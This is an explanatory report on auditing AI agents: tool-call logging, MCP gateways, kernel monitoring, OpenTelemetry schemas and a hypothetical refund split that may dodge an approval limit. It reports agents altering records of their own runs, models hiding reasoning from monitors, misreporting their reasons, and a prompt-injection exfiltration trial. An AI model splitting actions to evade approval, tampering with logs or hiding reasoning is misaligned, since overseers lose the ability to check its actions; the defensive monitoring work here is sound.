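# Keeping autonomous systems auditable: open interfaces, model lineage and observability hooks

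## What an auditor needs from an autonomous system

An auditor uses evidence produced by others to establish what happened and whether it complied with the rules. Auditors of an autonomous system work from the records the software made while it ran, much as financial auditors work from invoices and ledgers. Those records exist only if someone designed the system to produce them.

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools or machinery, with little step-by-step instruction. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside function such as a payment or a database query. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent products and includes only those that work with little oversight, pursue goals that take several steps, change their surroundings and handle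 loosely specified tasks. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls without help and have write access to a computer.

### How an agent runs

At the centre of most current agents sits a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot itself pay a customer or delete a file. Ordinary program code around it does that, and Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word "harness" for all the code that runs between one model call and the next. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI:

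1. The harness assembles an input (the prompt) from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and the earlier conversation.
2. The model produces an output, which is either a final answer or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

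Anthropic, another AI company, describes the same cycle in the documentation for its own agent software. In its example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and then reports success. Bolin notes that in a longer run, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

The agent affects the outside world in step 3, so the harness is the natural place to keep a record. Developers also put hooks in the harness. These are defined points where outside code can record, block or change what happens.

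When the harness refuses a tool call, it returns the refusal to the model as the result of that call. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A log of only the successful calls therefore omits part of what led to them. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long run approaches the limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of users' constraints. An auditor who wants to know which rules were in the model's prompt when it acted needs the prompt as it stood at that step, which may be quite different from the prompt at the start of the run.

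### Auditability, observability and explanation

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can tell whether the system followed its rules and who must answer for any breach. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to determine this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A system can be auditable before anyone has audited it, and an auditor can spend weeks on a system that lacks this property without reaching a firm conclusion.

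This idea of accountability is narrower than the one in political science. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Logs don't provide a forum or consequences, so a company might have perfect records of everything its agent did and still not have to answer to anyone.

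Observability is a term from engineering. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that helps programmers build software that records its own activity, defines it as the ability to understand a system from the outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. Much of the data for this consists of traces and spans. A trace records one whole run, and a span records one timed step in that run and links it to the step that caused it. Engineers usually use this data to find out why something broke, which they can often do even if any colleague could edit the log and it has no field for who approved what.

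An auditor usually cannot tell from existing records whether an agent followed rules about the order and timing of events. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment that replayed such records through a program that checks these rules. The records rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so for rules that depend on history, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

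If a user asks an agent why it made a payment, the answer is itself model output. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write each record to a store that the agent cannot modify. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, likewise recommends that people reconstruct a decision from records and treat the agent's own narrative as "a claim to test". But Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of their 30 agents display a summary of the model's reasoning without a detailed trace of its tool calls, which leaves users without the means to test that summary.

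### Five questions and one verdict

For Nian and colleagues, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five slots:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

The first slot, s, holds the action under audit, and c holds the context in which it occurred. The finding, ν, is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The component or chain of components responsible goes in r, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record against alteration, so that an auditor can trust it. An auditor needs all five. Most of the cases below follow examples in *Auditable Agents*, and in each case the evidence is inadequate for a different slot.

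An auditor needs to know what happened. If an agent queries a customer database and the log records the call but not the query or the data returned, the auditor may know when the call took place and who started it, but not what the agent looked up. Nian and colleagues use two measures to detect such gaps. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for the actions that do appear, so a log can score 1 on coverage and nearly 0 on fidelity.

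An auditor needs to know the context in which a system acted. For example, a log may fully describe an agent reading customer records and then sending an email, but omit that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the rewritten version. Without those steps, the auditor cannot tell a run with no blocked actions from a retry that bypassed a rule. A log with no approval step may mean that nobody gave approval or that nobody recorded it, and Nian and colleagues treat telling the two apart as an open problem.

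An auditor needs to be able to tell whether a system complied with policy. Suppose a policy requires a user's approval before a certain tool runs, but the log format has no field for approvals. The auditor can see every call to the tool and the policy is clear, yet the result is undecidable, a third value alongside "comply" and "violate" that the paper writes as ⊥. The paper proves a simple proposition that if a rule depends on a field, and that field is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, then the rule is undecidable from that log. Adding more entries without the field doesn't help. Whoever chooses a log's fields therefore also determines, perhaps years ahead, which rules anyone will be able to check from it.

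An auditor needs to be able to trace who was responsible for an action. For example, agent A passes a task to agent B, which runs a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B as the caller, but not that A initiated the task or that the system selected the add-on during the run. The auditor can identify the action and may be able to show a breach, but can't trace responsibility beyond B.

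The auditor also needs to know **whether the evidence can be trusted**. A log may seem to contain the answers to the other four questions. But if it sits in an ordinary database table that its owner can edit without leaving a trace, the auditor can't prove its accuracy to a customer who disputes it, even if every entry is true.

The slots are less separate than the notation suggests. In the email case, the missing context can also make compliance undecidable, because an auditor couldn't tell whether the system had broken a rule against retrying blocked messages. Nian and colleagues accept that compliance depends on actions and context, and that the other four answers depend on integrity.

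They also define auditability relative to a particular run, log and set of rules, and to minimum scores that each deployment sets for itself, but they give no guidance on how high those minimums should be. The rules must be machine-checkable, which excludes many important ones, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. They argue only informally that five questions suffice, and they have not yet taken a deployed system through a complete audit. The framework is most convincing as a list of ways evidence can fall short, which can be useful even if it is not exhaustive.

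### What can be open

People who want auditable systems often ask for open ones, but "open" can mean several things. An open format is a published specification that anyone may implement, such as one for log entries, though the data written in it may still be secret. An open interface is a published way for other programs to connect. The source code of the harness may be open, and so may the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output. The records of what the agent did may also be open, either to an auditor or to everyone.

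Agents with open interfaces often have closed code. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, while 23 are fully closed as products. So at least 13 combine the open interface with closed code. Only 7 publish their framework or harness.

Codex, one of the seven, is only partly open to inspection. OpenAI publishes the agent's code, and users can point it at any server that implements the same interface. But Bolin explains that the model's reasoning passes from step to step as encrypted content with a readable summary. When a long conversation is shortened, the condensed version also includes an encrypted part. Users can read the code that handles this encrypted content, but not the content itself.

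The Model Openness Framework, which *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) summarises, lists 17 components of a model that a developer can release or withhold, including weights, training code, training data and evaluation results. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems that release everything needed for independent reproduction, and uses "open weights" for those that release the weights and the code to run them but withhold the training data. The difference matters to anyone checking where a model came from because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data.

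To explain a particular incident, an auditor most needs records made at the time, because published weights and code show what a system could do but not what it did. A company could in principle give an auditor complete and protected records without opening its model, or open its model and keep no records. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) makes a more general version of this point. It distinguishes the properties of a release from the actions it allows and the effects people hope for, and argues that the properties guarantee neither. Its example is a model whose licence permits anyone to modify it, although most people cannot afford the computing power to do so.

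### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a person must approve any refund above 300 euros. A customer asks for a refund of 480 euros. The agent makes two payments of 240 euros, each below the limit. The shop had started using a new version of the model the day before.

Several explanations fit these facts. The agent may have tried to pay 480 euros, been refused and tried another way. A summary may have dropped the rule from the prompt. The customer may have returned two articles at 240 euros each and asked for separate payments. Someone may even have approved the full sum. An auditor would need the following to choose between these explanations.

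| Question | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Both payment calls, with amounts, recipient, order number, times and the payment service's replies |
| In what context? | The customer's request; any earlier attempt or refusal; any request for approval; the prompt as it stood before each payment |
| Did it comply? | The wording of the rule in force that day; whether 300 euros applies to each payment or to the whole refund; any approval, with its time and scope |
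| Who was responsible? | Who or what started the run; which model version produced the calls; who deployed that version; who configured the limit and the payment tool |
| Does the evidence deserve trust? | Which program wrote the records; who could have changed them since; what would reveal a change |

The records an auditor needs depend on how the rule is worded. If the limit applies to each payment, the two amounts are enough to check compliance. If it applies to the whole refund, the auditor also needs a record linking both payments to the same request. Without that link, the auditor can't determine whether the system complied, however complete the other records are. The new model version is only a suspicious coincidence until someone can show that it handled the request, what had changed in it, and whether the old version would have paid the customer differently.

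## Open interfaces and the points where actions can be observed

An auditor of the refund case needs a record of both 240-euro payments, and that record has to be made somewhere between the model and the payment service. If every tool connects to the agent in its own way, the shop has to build a separate recorder for each one. With a published interface, all tools use the same message format, so one recorder can cover them all, including tools the shop adds later. The recorder can also come from a company other than the agent's maker, which matters if that maker is being audited.

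### One tool call, from the model to the server and back

The most prominent interface of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which most agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* support. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when a new version came out in July 2026.

*Model Context Protocol in OCaml*, a programming project, includes a copy of an older official text that describes MCP's three roles. The host is the application the user runs, and it contains one or more clients. Servers offer the tools. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a text format in which one program names a function for another to run and supplies the arguments.

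Suppose that the shop's refund tool is an MCP server on another machine. One payment then takes this path:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the host puts their names and descriptions into the model's prompt.
2. The model produces a tool call that contains the tool's name, an order number and an amount.
3. The host hands the call to the client, which packs it into a message and sends it over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use.
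4. The server asks the payment service to pay the customer.
5. The server returns the result to the client, and the host adds it to the prompt for the next step.

A shortened version of the message in step 3 might look like this:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_payment

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 17, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund_payment",
            "arguments": {"order": "A-1093", "amount_eur": 240}}}
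```

A gateway is a separate program that can sit between the client and the server and relay their messages. It can record each message, block it, or hold it until a person decides whether to send it on. The server's reply comes back through the same gateway, so one hook captures both the request and the result.

The two lines that begin with "Mcp-" are headers, which sit outside the body of the message. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the July version requires them on requests sent over HTTP, so a gateway can sort calls by tool without opening the body. Developers can also have selected arguments copied into headers, which the shop could use to expose the amount. The specification defines an error for headers that do not match the body, but if a gateway uses only the headers, something else must compare the two.

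Other changes in the same version make an auditor's work harder. MCP used to have sessions, whose identifier linked the requests in one connection. Now each request stands alone. This makes large services easier to run, but when a gateway receives two payments for one refund, nothing built in links them. Clients can add a trace identifier to each request, using a convention documented in the changelog. Without one, the auditor has to rely on something in the arguments, such as the order number. The specification recommends that clients identify themselves, but the name they give is self-reported.

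If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new identifier, even though the server may already have made the payment. Another possible explanation for the refund case is therefore that the agent intended a single payment of 240 euros, lost the connection and paid again. At the gateway, a resent payment and a deliberate second one can look the same. A record of what the model produced in step 2 would show whether it asked for one payment or two.

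The protocol also lets a server respond to a request by asking for more input before it completes the call. The client then repeats the original request with the answer attached. A refund tool could use this to request confirmation. The gateway would then have a record of the question and the answer, but the record would not show whether a person or a program had supplied the answer.

MCP itself does little of the recording. The July version deprecates its logging feature and points developers to ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry. Some calls also don't cross a network. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that MCP's designers first had in mind a single application that talks to a server process on the same machine. Those calls wouldn't pass through a network gateway, so the shop would need a hook somewhere else.

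### Where hooks can sit

Hooks can sit in four layers, and each would capture something different about one of the 240-euro payments.

| Layer | What a hook there could capture | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The model's request to pay, the prompt at that moment and the result | The agent's developer |
| Gateway | The request as it left the host, and the server's reply | The organisation that runs the gateway, such as the shop |
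| Operating system | A process on the shop's machine that connects to the refund server | Whoever administers the machine |
| Model | The reasoning the model wrote before the request, and the numbers it computed | The model's provider, or the shop if it runs the model itself |

### Callbacks in the agent framework

Many developers build their harness on a framework, a library that supplies the basic loop. Frameworks often offer callbacks, functions that run at set moments, such as just before a tool call. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), a callback intercepts every tool call and looks up any earlier verdict on the same tool and arguments in less than 5 milliseconds. If there is no earlier verdict, the full set of checks runs before the tool can, and a blocked tool never runs.

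*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) does something similar with a wrapper around each tool function. Every call first goes to a separate service for a decision, and the service records the call's input, the policy version and an identifier that links the request to its record. A hook at this layer can therefore capture attempts that never left the host, and would show whether the refund agent first tried to pay 480 euros.

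Ensuring that every relevant action is recorded is difficult. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) finds that developers of current frameworks scatter permission checks across the code for individual tools and apply logging inconsistently. Yu proposes writing the recording code once and attaching it to every relevant function, so that it runs before the function, after it and whenever it fails. The design calls for recording parameters too, but the printed example stores only the time, session, function name and phase. A team that copied only the example would be able to tell that two payments took place, but not how much they were for.

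Even a callback on every tool can miss some actions. If a tool runs a shell command, the callback can record the command but may miss the programs that the command starts. *ElephantBroker* has a second hook between the agent and the model, partly to catch tool calls in the model's output that bypass the callback.

Callbacks also run in the same process as the software they monitor. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) examines a family of open-source agents that users extend with plugins, and warns that each plugin brings new code into the part of the system that everything else has to trust. It also lists logs distorted by an attacker's content among the likely failures. Callbacks give an auditor the fullest account of a run, but the agent's developer, and perhaps a plugin's author, could change that account. They add little delay, but someone has to keep the hooks working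 as the framework changes.

### Gateways, and what the Aegis tests show

A gateway runs as a separate program, so a shop can put it under the control of people who did not build the agent. But the gateway has access only to the contents of the messages that pass through it, which usually exclude the customer's conversation and the rest of the prompt. It also does not cover tools that run inside the host.

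A gateway in front of a tool also has to rely largely on the tool's description being accurate. If the refund server sent customer data to an advertising firm each time it made a payment, the gateway would record two ordinary refunds. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that descriptions may omit hidden capabilities or side effects, so it also examines tools through trial runs and their source code before admitting them.

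The most complete published figures for a gate on tool calls are for Aegis, which Nian and colleagues present as evidence that such checks are practical. Aegis combines two of the layers, since code in the agent's framework extracts each call and sends it over HTTP for a decision. The gate extracts all text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

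Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks in three programming languages. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set covering seven categories, including prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads) and data theft. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would be unlikely to notice this, since a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

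Aegis records each tool call in a signed log, with the tool's name, all its arguments, the output, the time and the decision. The log distinguishes between blocked, held and approved calls, which many logs do not. It also records who ran the call and in which session, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it.

The timing results are convincing within their limits. The 48 blocked attacks are much weaker evidence, because someone chose which attacks to include, and a real attacker can study the gate and try something that person didn't think of. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would block all 48 about one time in twenty.

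The false alarm rate may not carry over either. The benign calls were tasks such as database queries, file reads and text processing, and a shop whose agent mostly issues refunds could see a quite different rate. Even a low rate can create a lot of work. If one call in 10,000 were an attack and the gate caught it, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would mean about 120 legitimate calls stopped for that one attack. Reviewers who see 120 false alarms for every real attack may well start approving calls without checking them.

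*AgentTrust* (2026) shows how closely a score can depend on the test. The gate reached the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that its own developers assembled. Loading four optional rules for compatibility with the benchmark raised this to 97.0%, or six more correct verdicts. Those rules may be sensible, but the gain is weak evidence of how the gate would handle calls outside the benchmark.

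*AgentTrust* also looks for seven attack patterns that unfold over several steps. Catching the problem in the refund case requires this ability, but tests made of single calls can't measure it. Each 240-euro payment looks normal by itself, so a gate that checks calls one at a time would let both through, even if it had scored well on those tests.

### Files, processes and connections

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. These requests to the kernel are known as system calls. A hook on them works whichever framework the developer chose, and it also covers programs that the agent starts through a shell command.

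*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors an agent without requiring changes to it. It uses eBPF, which lets administrators run small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. One program records when the agent or any of its descendant processes starts a process, opens a file or makes a connection. Another attaches to the software that encrypts the agent's traffic with the model, and copies prompts and responses in readable form.

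The hooks made the coding agent Claude Code take an average of 2.9% longer on three programming tasks, each run three times with the hooks and three times without. The increases for the individual tasks were 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, but with so few runs, the differences between them probably mean little.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) reports far higher overhead for a different method. Its portable collector, designed for Windows, macOS and Linux, takes repeated snapshots of the running processes and connections. In paired trials on Linux with identical work, the median slowdown was 408.8% for the shortest workload (from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds), 85.2% for a medium one and 62.3% for the longest (from about 4.1 to 6.7 seconds).

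These percentages are not directly comparable with AgentSight's. Wong and Chen's workloads consist almost entirely of file operations and short processes, which a collector affects most, whereas a coding agent also spends time waiting for its model. The percentages still show that the overhead of monitoring the operating system is not always small, and Wong and Chen decline to call their collector low-overhead.

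Snapshots also miss whatever begins and ends between them. To measure this, Wong and Chen started short-lived processes at random moments and counted how many the collector detected. They did this 30 times for each combination of process duration and snapshot interval.

| Median lifetime of the process | Time between snapshots | Caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 |
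| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 |

If an auditor finds no trace of a program in such a record, they can't conclude that it never ran. On Linux, *ExecWeave* can instead follow the system calls of a chosen process and its descendants. This gives stronger evidence, but the paper includes no controlled comparison of the overhead.

Neither system can trace an action onto someone else's machine. In the refund case, the shop's operating system would show a connection to the refund server, and the two payments might even share one connection. No hook on the shop's side could record what the server then did. A collector that copies prompts and responses also creates a privacy risk, because it copies the personal details that customers type into them.

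### Linking events to the agent's purpose

A kernel record might show that a process read a file of customer addresses and then contacted an outside server, but not whether the agent was answering a customer's question or following an attacker's instructions. The framework's log may contain the request but not the file access. Zheng and colleagues call this separation the semantic gap. Closing it requires working out which low-level events belong to which tool call.

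AgentSight links model responses to system events after the fact, using three clues. It builds a tree of processes to trace a program back to the agent that started it. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response. It also searches for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both the response and a later system call.

In one trial, hidden instructions in a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model read the merged events and classified them as an attack with high confidence. This is a single case, and the paper does not report how often the second model raises false alarms on ordinary runs.

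Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their three clues definitively establish cause. If two agents run the same command within half a second of each other, timing and matching text may fit both. Wong and Chen consider a wrong link potentially worse than a missing one, because one agent can then be blamed for what another did.

Their own rule is stricter. For a command s that an agent declared, let K(s) be the set of recorded processes that fit it within a limited time, by default at most three seconds. The link φ(s) is then

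φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and ⊥ otherwise

so the system links the command to a process r only if r is the sole candidate. If there are several candidates or none, it makes no link, which the symbol ⊥ stands for here. It labels every link it does make as inferred, and keeps the supporting events so that an auditor can look at them.

Wong and Chen demonstrate a serious weakness in the rule. If the true process is missing from a record and one similar process remains, the rule can find a single candidate and link the command to the wrong process. They showed this by removing the true process from a test record, but it could easily happen in practice because their snapshots often miss short-lived processes. On the same small set of artificial cases, a much simpler rule that compared only the program's path did just as well, so the tests give no reason to prefer the more elaborate rule.

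*AgentBouncer* (2026) avoids much of this guesswork. Before a tool runs, the agent's software registers the call, including the tool's description and the model response that led to it. While the tool runs, the system uses that registration to decide whether to allow or deny each system call and network request it intercepts. When the tool finishes, the agent's software cancels the registration and tells the model what was denied.

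This makes the link firmer, but it again relies on the agent's own software to register each call correctly and at the right time. AgentSight does not require the agent's software to do this. A team that wants both could pass a shared identifier from the tool call down to the process, which Wong and Chen suggest as a replacement for their matching rule. This would work only if the makers of agents, tools and gateways all adopted it.

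### Written reasoning and internal activations

The model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, might reveal why the agent split the refund, which none of the hooks described so far would. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or call a tool. If those steps mentioned staying under the 300-euro limit, that would be strong evidence that the agent had split the payment on purpose, but not proof, because the text may not reflect everything that influenced the model's output.

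Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's chain of thought offers a unique opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training choices would affect it.

Evidence of that fragility has since accumulated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this ability might change.

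*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The results come from AISI's own tests of frontier models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this puts at risk the common practice of having one AI system review another's actions and reasoning text.

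According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve considerably harder problems without writing out any steps, and they can better control what they write when testers ask them to. The institute did not measure how often models exercise that control in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour would require long reasoning or be hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Google and OpenAI have reported similar declines in their recent models.

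Because of the decline, an auditor can infer less than before from the absence of a passage describing a plan to get around the limit. How much less may depend partly on how the developer trained the model, which the shop usually can't find out. When such a passage does appear, it is still very valuable evidence. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs, and that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. Someone reading the reasoning could have learned of the attempts, but the attempts are also a good reason to store every record where the agent can't write to it.

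Hooks can also read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Researchers can train small classifiers to look for patterns in these numbers. Such a classifier does not depend on what the model writes, but an auditor would find its statistical result harder to interpret than a sentence about a refund limit. *Governed MCP* (2026) uses the scores that a model assigns to possible next pieces of text as one of six checks on each tool call. This check takes enough computation that a simple text filter runs first, in an average of 7.5 millionths of a second. In one benchmark, the filter alone caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts.

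Only someone who runs the model can install a hook on its activations. If the shop rents a closed model, the provider runs it and also decides how much of the written reasoning to pass on in readable form, as OpenAI does with Codex. An auditor of the refund case might have a complete gateway record of both payments and still have to ask the provider for the reasoning that explains them.

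## Shared formats for recording events

Hooks in the shop's agent framework, its gateway and the refund server might all record the same 240-euro payment. If one record stores the amount as "amount_eur", another stores it in cents as "value", and the third omits it, an auditor has to translate the records before comparing them. An event schema avoids this with an agreed list of the fields that each record must or may contain and a definition of each.

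For agents, the main shared schema comes from OpenTelemetry. According to FutureAGI, a company that sells monitoring tools, the project defines a format for sending data between programs, a model of what a span contains, and conventions for naming fields. Two products can share the format and the model but still name their fields differently. An auditor could then load both sets of records but couldn't search them with one query.

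### Spans, parents and context

A span has a start time, an end time, an identifier and a set of named fields called attributes. It also includes the identifier of its trace and, unless it is the first span, the identifier of its parent, usually the step that started it. Software can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if spans from several machines arrive out of order.

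This works across programs only if the identifiers travel with each request, which engineers call context propagation. "Context" here means a few identifiers, which is much less than the context an auditor needs to judge an action. Over HTTP, the caller usually adds a header in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0a52d94b4f7f8e31b6c05d2a9f14-c1a40b7e92d35f60-01
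```

The header's four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the trace. A refund server that reads this header can make the calling span the parent of its own span, so the shop's records and the server's fit into one tree. The server's operator still has to record spans and agree to share them.

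A program that starts another program on the same machine sends no such header. In September, OpenTelemetry (2026) asked users to help stabilise a way of passing the identifiers through environment variables, settings that a new process inherits from the one that started it. This method could supply the shared identifier that Wong and Chen suggested for linking a tool call to its processes.

Nian and colleagues point out that a trace, even with parent identifiers, records what each step did but not what it relied on. If an agent makes two payments, both may have the same parent, so the auditor has to infer whether the second depended on the reply to the first.

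### Agent, model-call and tool-call spans

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give each attribute a requirement level. Recording software must always fill in required attributes, and must fill in conditionally required ones when a stated condition holds, such as when the information is available. It should normally include recommended attributes, and it records opt-in attributes only if someone switches them on.

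The table lists the attributes that matter most to an auditor, taken from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Span | Required | Conditionally required or recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (`invoke_agent`) | Operation, provider | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Input messages |
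| Model call (`chat`) | Operation, provider | Model requested; model that answered; conversation identifier; amount of text processed | Standing instructions; input and output messages; tool definitions |
| Tool call (`execute_tool`) | Operation | Tool name; call identifier; type of error, if the call failed | Arguments; result |

The only attribute required for a successful tool call is the operation name, "execute_tool". The tool's name is recommended but not required, so a developer could meet every requirement with a record showing only that some tool ran.

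The model-call span is more helpful in the refund case because it has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. The shop had switched to a new version the day before, and the second field could show which version handled the request. The provider field is less reliable. According to OpenTelemetry, the recording software fills it in from the information it has and may be wrong, since several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. Neither the model-call span nor the tool-call span has a field for an approval, the rule in force or the person the agent acted for.

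These lists date from before June 2026, when the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) dates the move to version 1.42.0 of the project's general conventions. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now contains only a notice that the project no longer maintains them there. Before the move, the project marked the conventions "Development", meaning users should expect changes. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository still had this status on 21 August and had no official release. The rest of OpenTelemetry is more settled, and in May the project reached graduated status in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts it.

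### Why message content is off by default

OpenTelemetry advises that recording software leave out instructions, messages and model output unless a developer opts in, because messages often contain customers' personal details. It also cites storage costs and the need to give one group of people access to operational data and another access to users' data. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that they may be sensitive.

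A developer who wants to record the messages can put them directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable for testing, or where the storage complies with privacy rules. For live systems that handle sensitive data or a lot of traffic, it recommends storing the messages elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. The shop could then let its engineers see how long each step took while allowing only auditors to open the conversation.

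This arrangement relies on a hook that receives the messages before they are stored. The hook may change them, for example by removing names, and any copy in the span should be the changed version. An auditor therefore can't assume that the stored text is exactly what the model received. The conventions also left a common format for the reference to be defined later, so another supplier's tool may be unable to find the stored messages.

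### The refund as a trace

Suppose that the shop recorded the two refund payments with the default settings. The trace might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

| Span | Identifier | Parent | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | a7f0 | none | 10:02:11.0 | 8.6 s |
| `chat` | b210 | a7f0 | 10:02:11.1 | 2.9 s |
| `execute_tool refund_payment` | c1a4 | a7f0 | 10:02:14.1 | 0.6 s |
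| `chat` | b6e8 | a7f0 | 10:02:14.8 | 1.8 s |
| `execute_tool refund_payment` | d93e | a7f0 | 10:02:16.7 | 0.5 s |
| `chat` | bf02 | a7f0 | 10:02:17.3 | 2.2 s |

The harness queried the model between the two payments, and the first payment has no error attached, so the second was probably not the client resending the first after a lost connection. But the trace contains no amounts, order numbers or record of what the customer asked for.

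A single tool call can produce two spans. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that developers can get duplicate spans when they add a recording library to a framework that already records itself. If the shop recorded the call identifier, it would help reveal duplicates, because two records of one call should share it.

Now suppose that the shop switches on the recording of arguments but strips out order numbers, because they could identify customers. Both payment spans then contain a single argument, an amount of 240 euros. At least two histories fit this record:

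- The customer returned one order worth 480 euros, and the agent split the refund. If the limit applies to the whole refund, a person should have approved it.
- The customer returned two orders worth 240 euros each, and the agent refunded them separately. Neither needed approval.

Nobody can tell from these spans which history is true. The shared trace identifier shows that both payments came from the same run, but one run can handle two orders. If the customer had asked for the second payment in a new message, the payments might not even share a trace. Last9, another monitoring company, points out that each request to a chatbot's server gets its own trace, so a ten-turn conversation produces ten unrelated traces. Only the conversation identifier would then connect the payments, and it would not show whether they belonged to the same order.

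If both spans include the order number A-1093, a program can group the payments by order, find that they total 480 euros and look for an approval. The conventions have no standard field for an order number, so the shop would have to keep it in the recorded arguments or add its own attribute, such as "shop.order.id". If privacy is a concern, the shop could replace each order number with a code that stays the same for that order, and keep the key elsewhere.

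### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

The missing order number is a case of Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields, Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents*. In formal terms, let π be a rule and F_π the set of fields that the rule requires. Let S_π be the set of steps whose records could help decide it, and assume that there is at least one. Finally, let R(s) be the set of fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log L. Then:

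if some field f in F_π is missing from R(s) for every s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ again means "undecidable". The auditor can decide the rule only if the fields recovered across all the steps in S_π include every field in F_π. The recovered fields do not include f, so the rule is undecidable however many entries the log contains.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. The proof is short because the word "required" nearly contains the conclusion. The two refund histories give a better reason to believe it. One breaks the rule and the other complies, but they leave identical records. Any method that uses only those records must give the same answer for both, so it can't be right about both.

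The proposition needs careful reading because it fixes in advance which fields an auditor needs, and these can depend on what happened as well as on the rule. For example, if the log reliably showed a single payment of 480 euros and no approval, the auditor would know that the agent had broken the rule, even without an order number.

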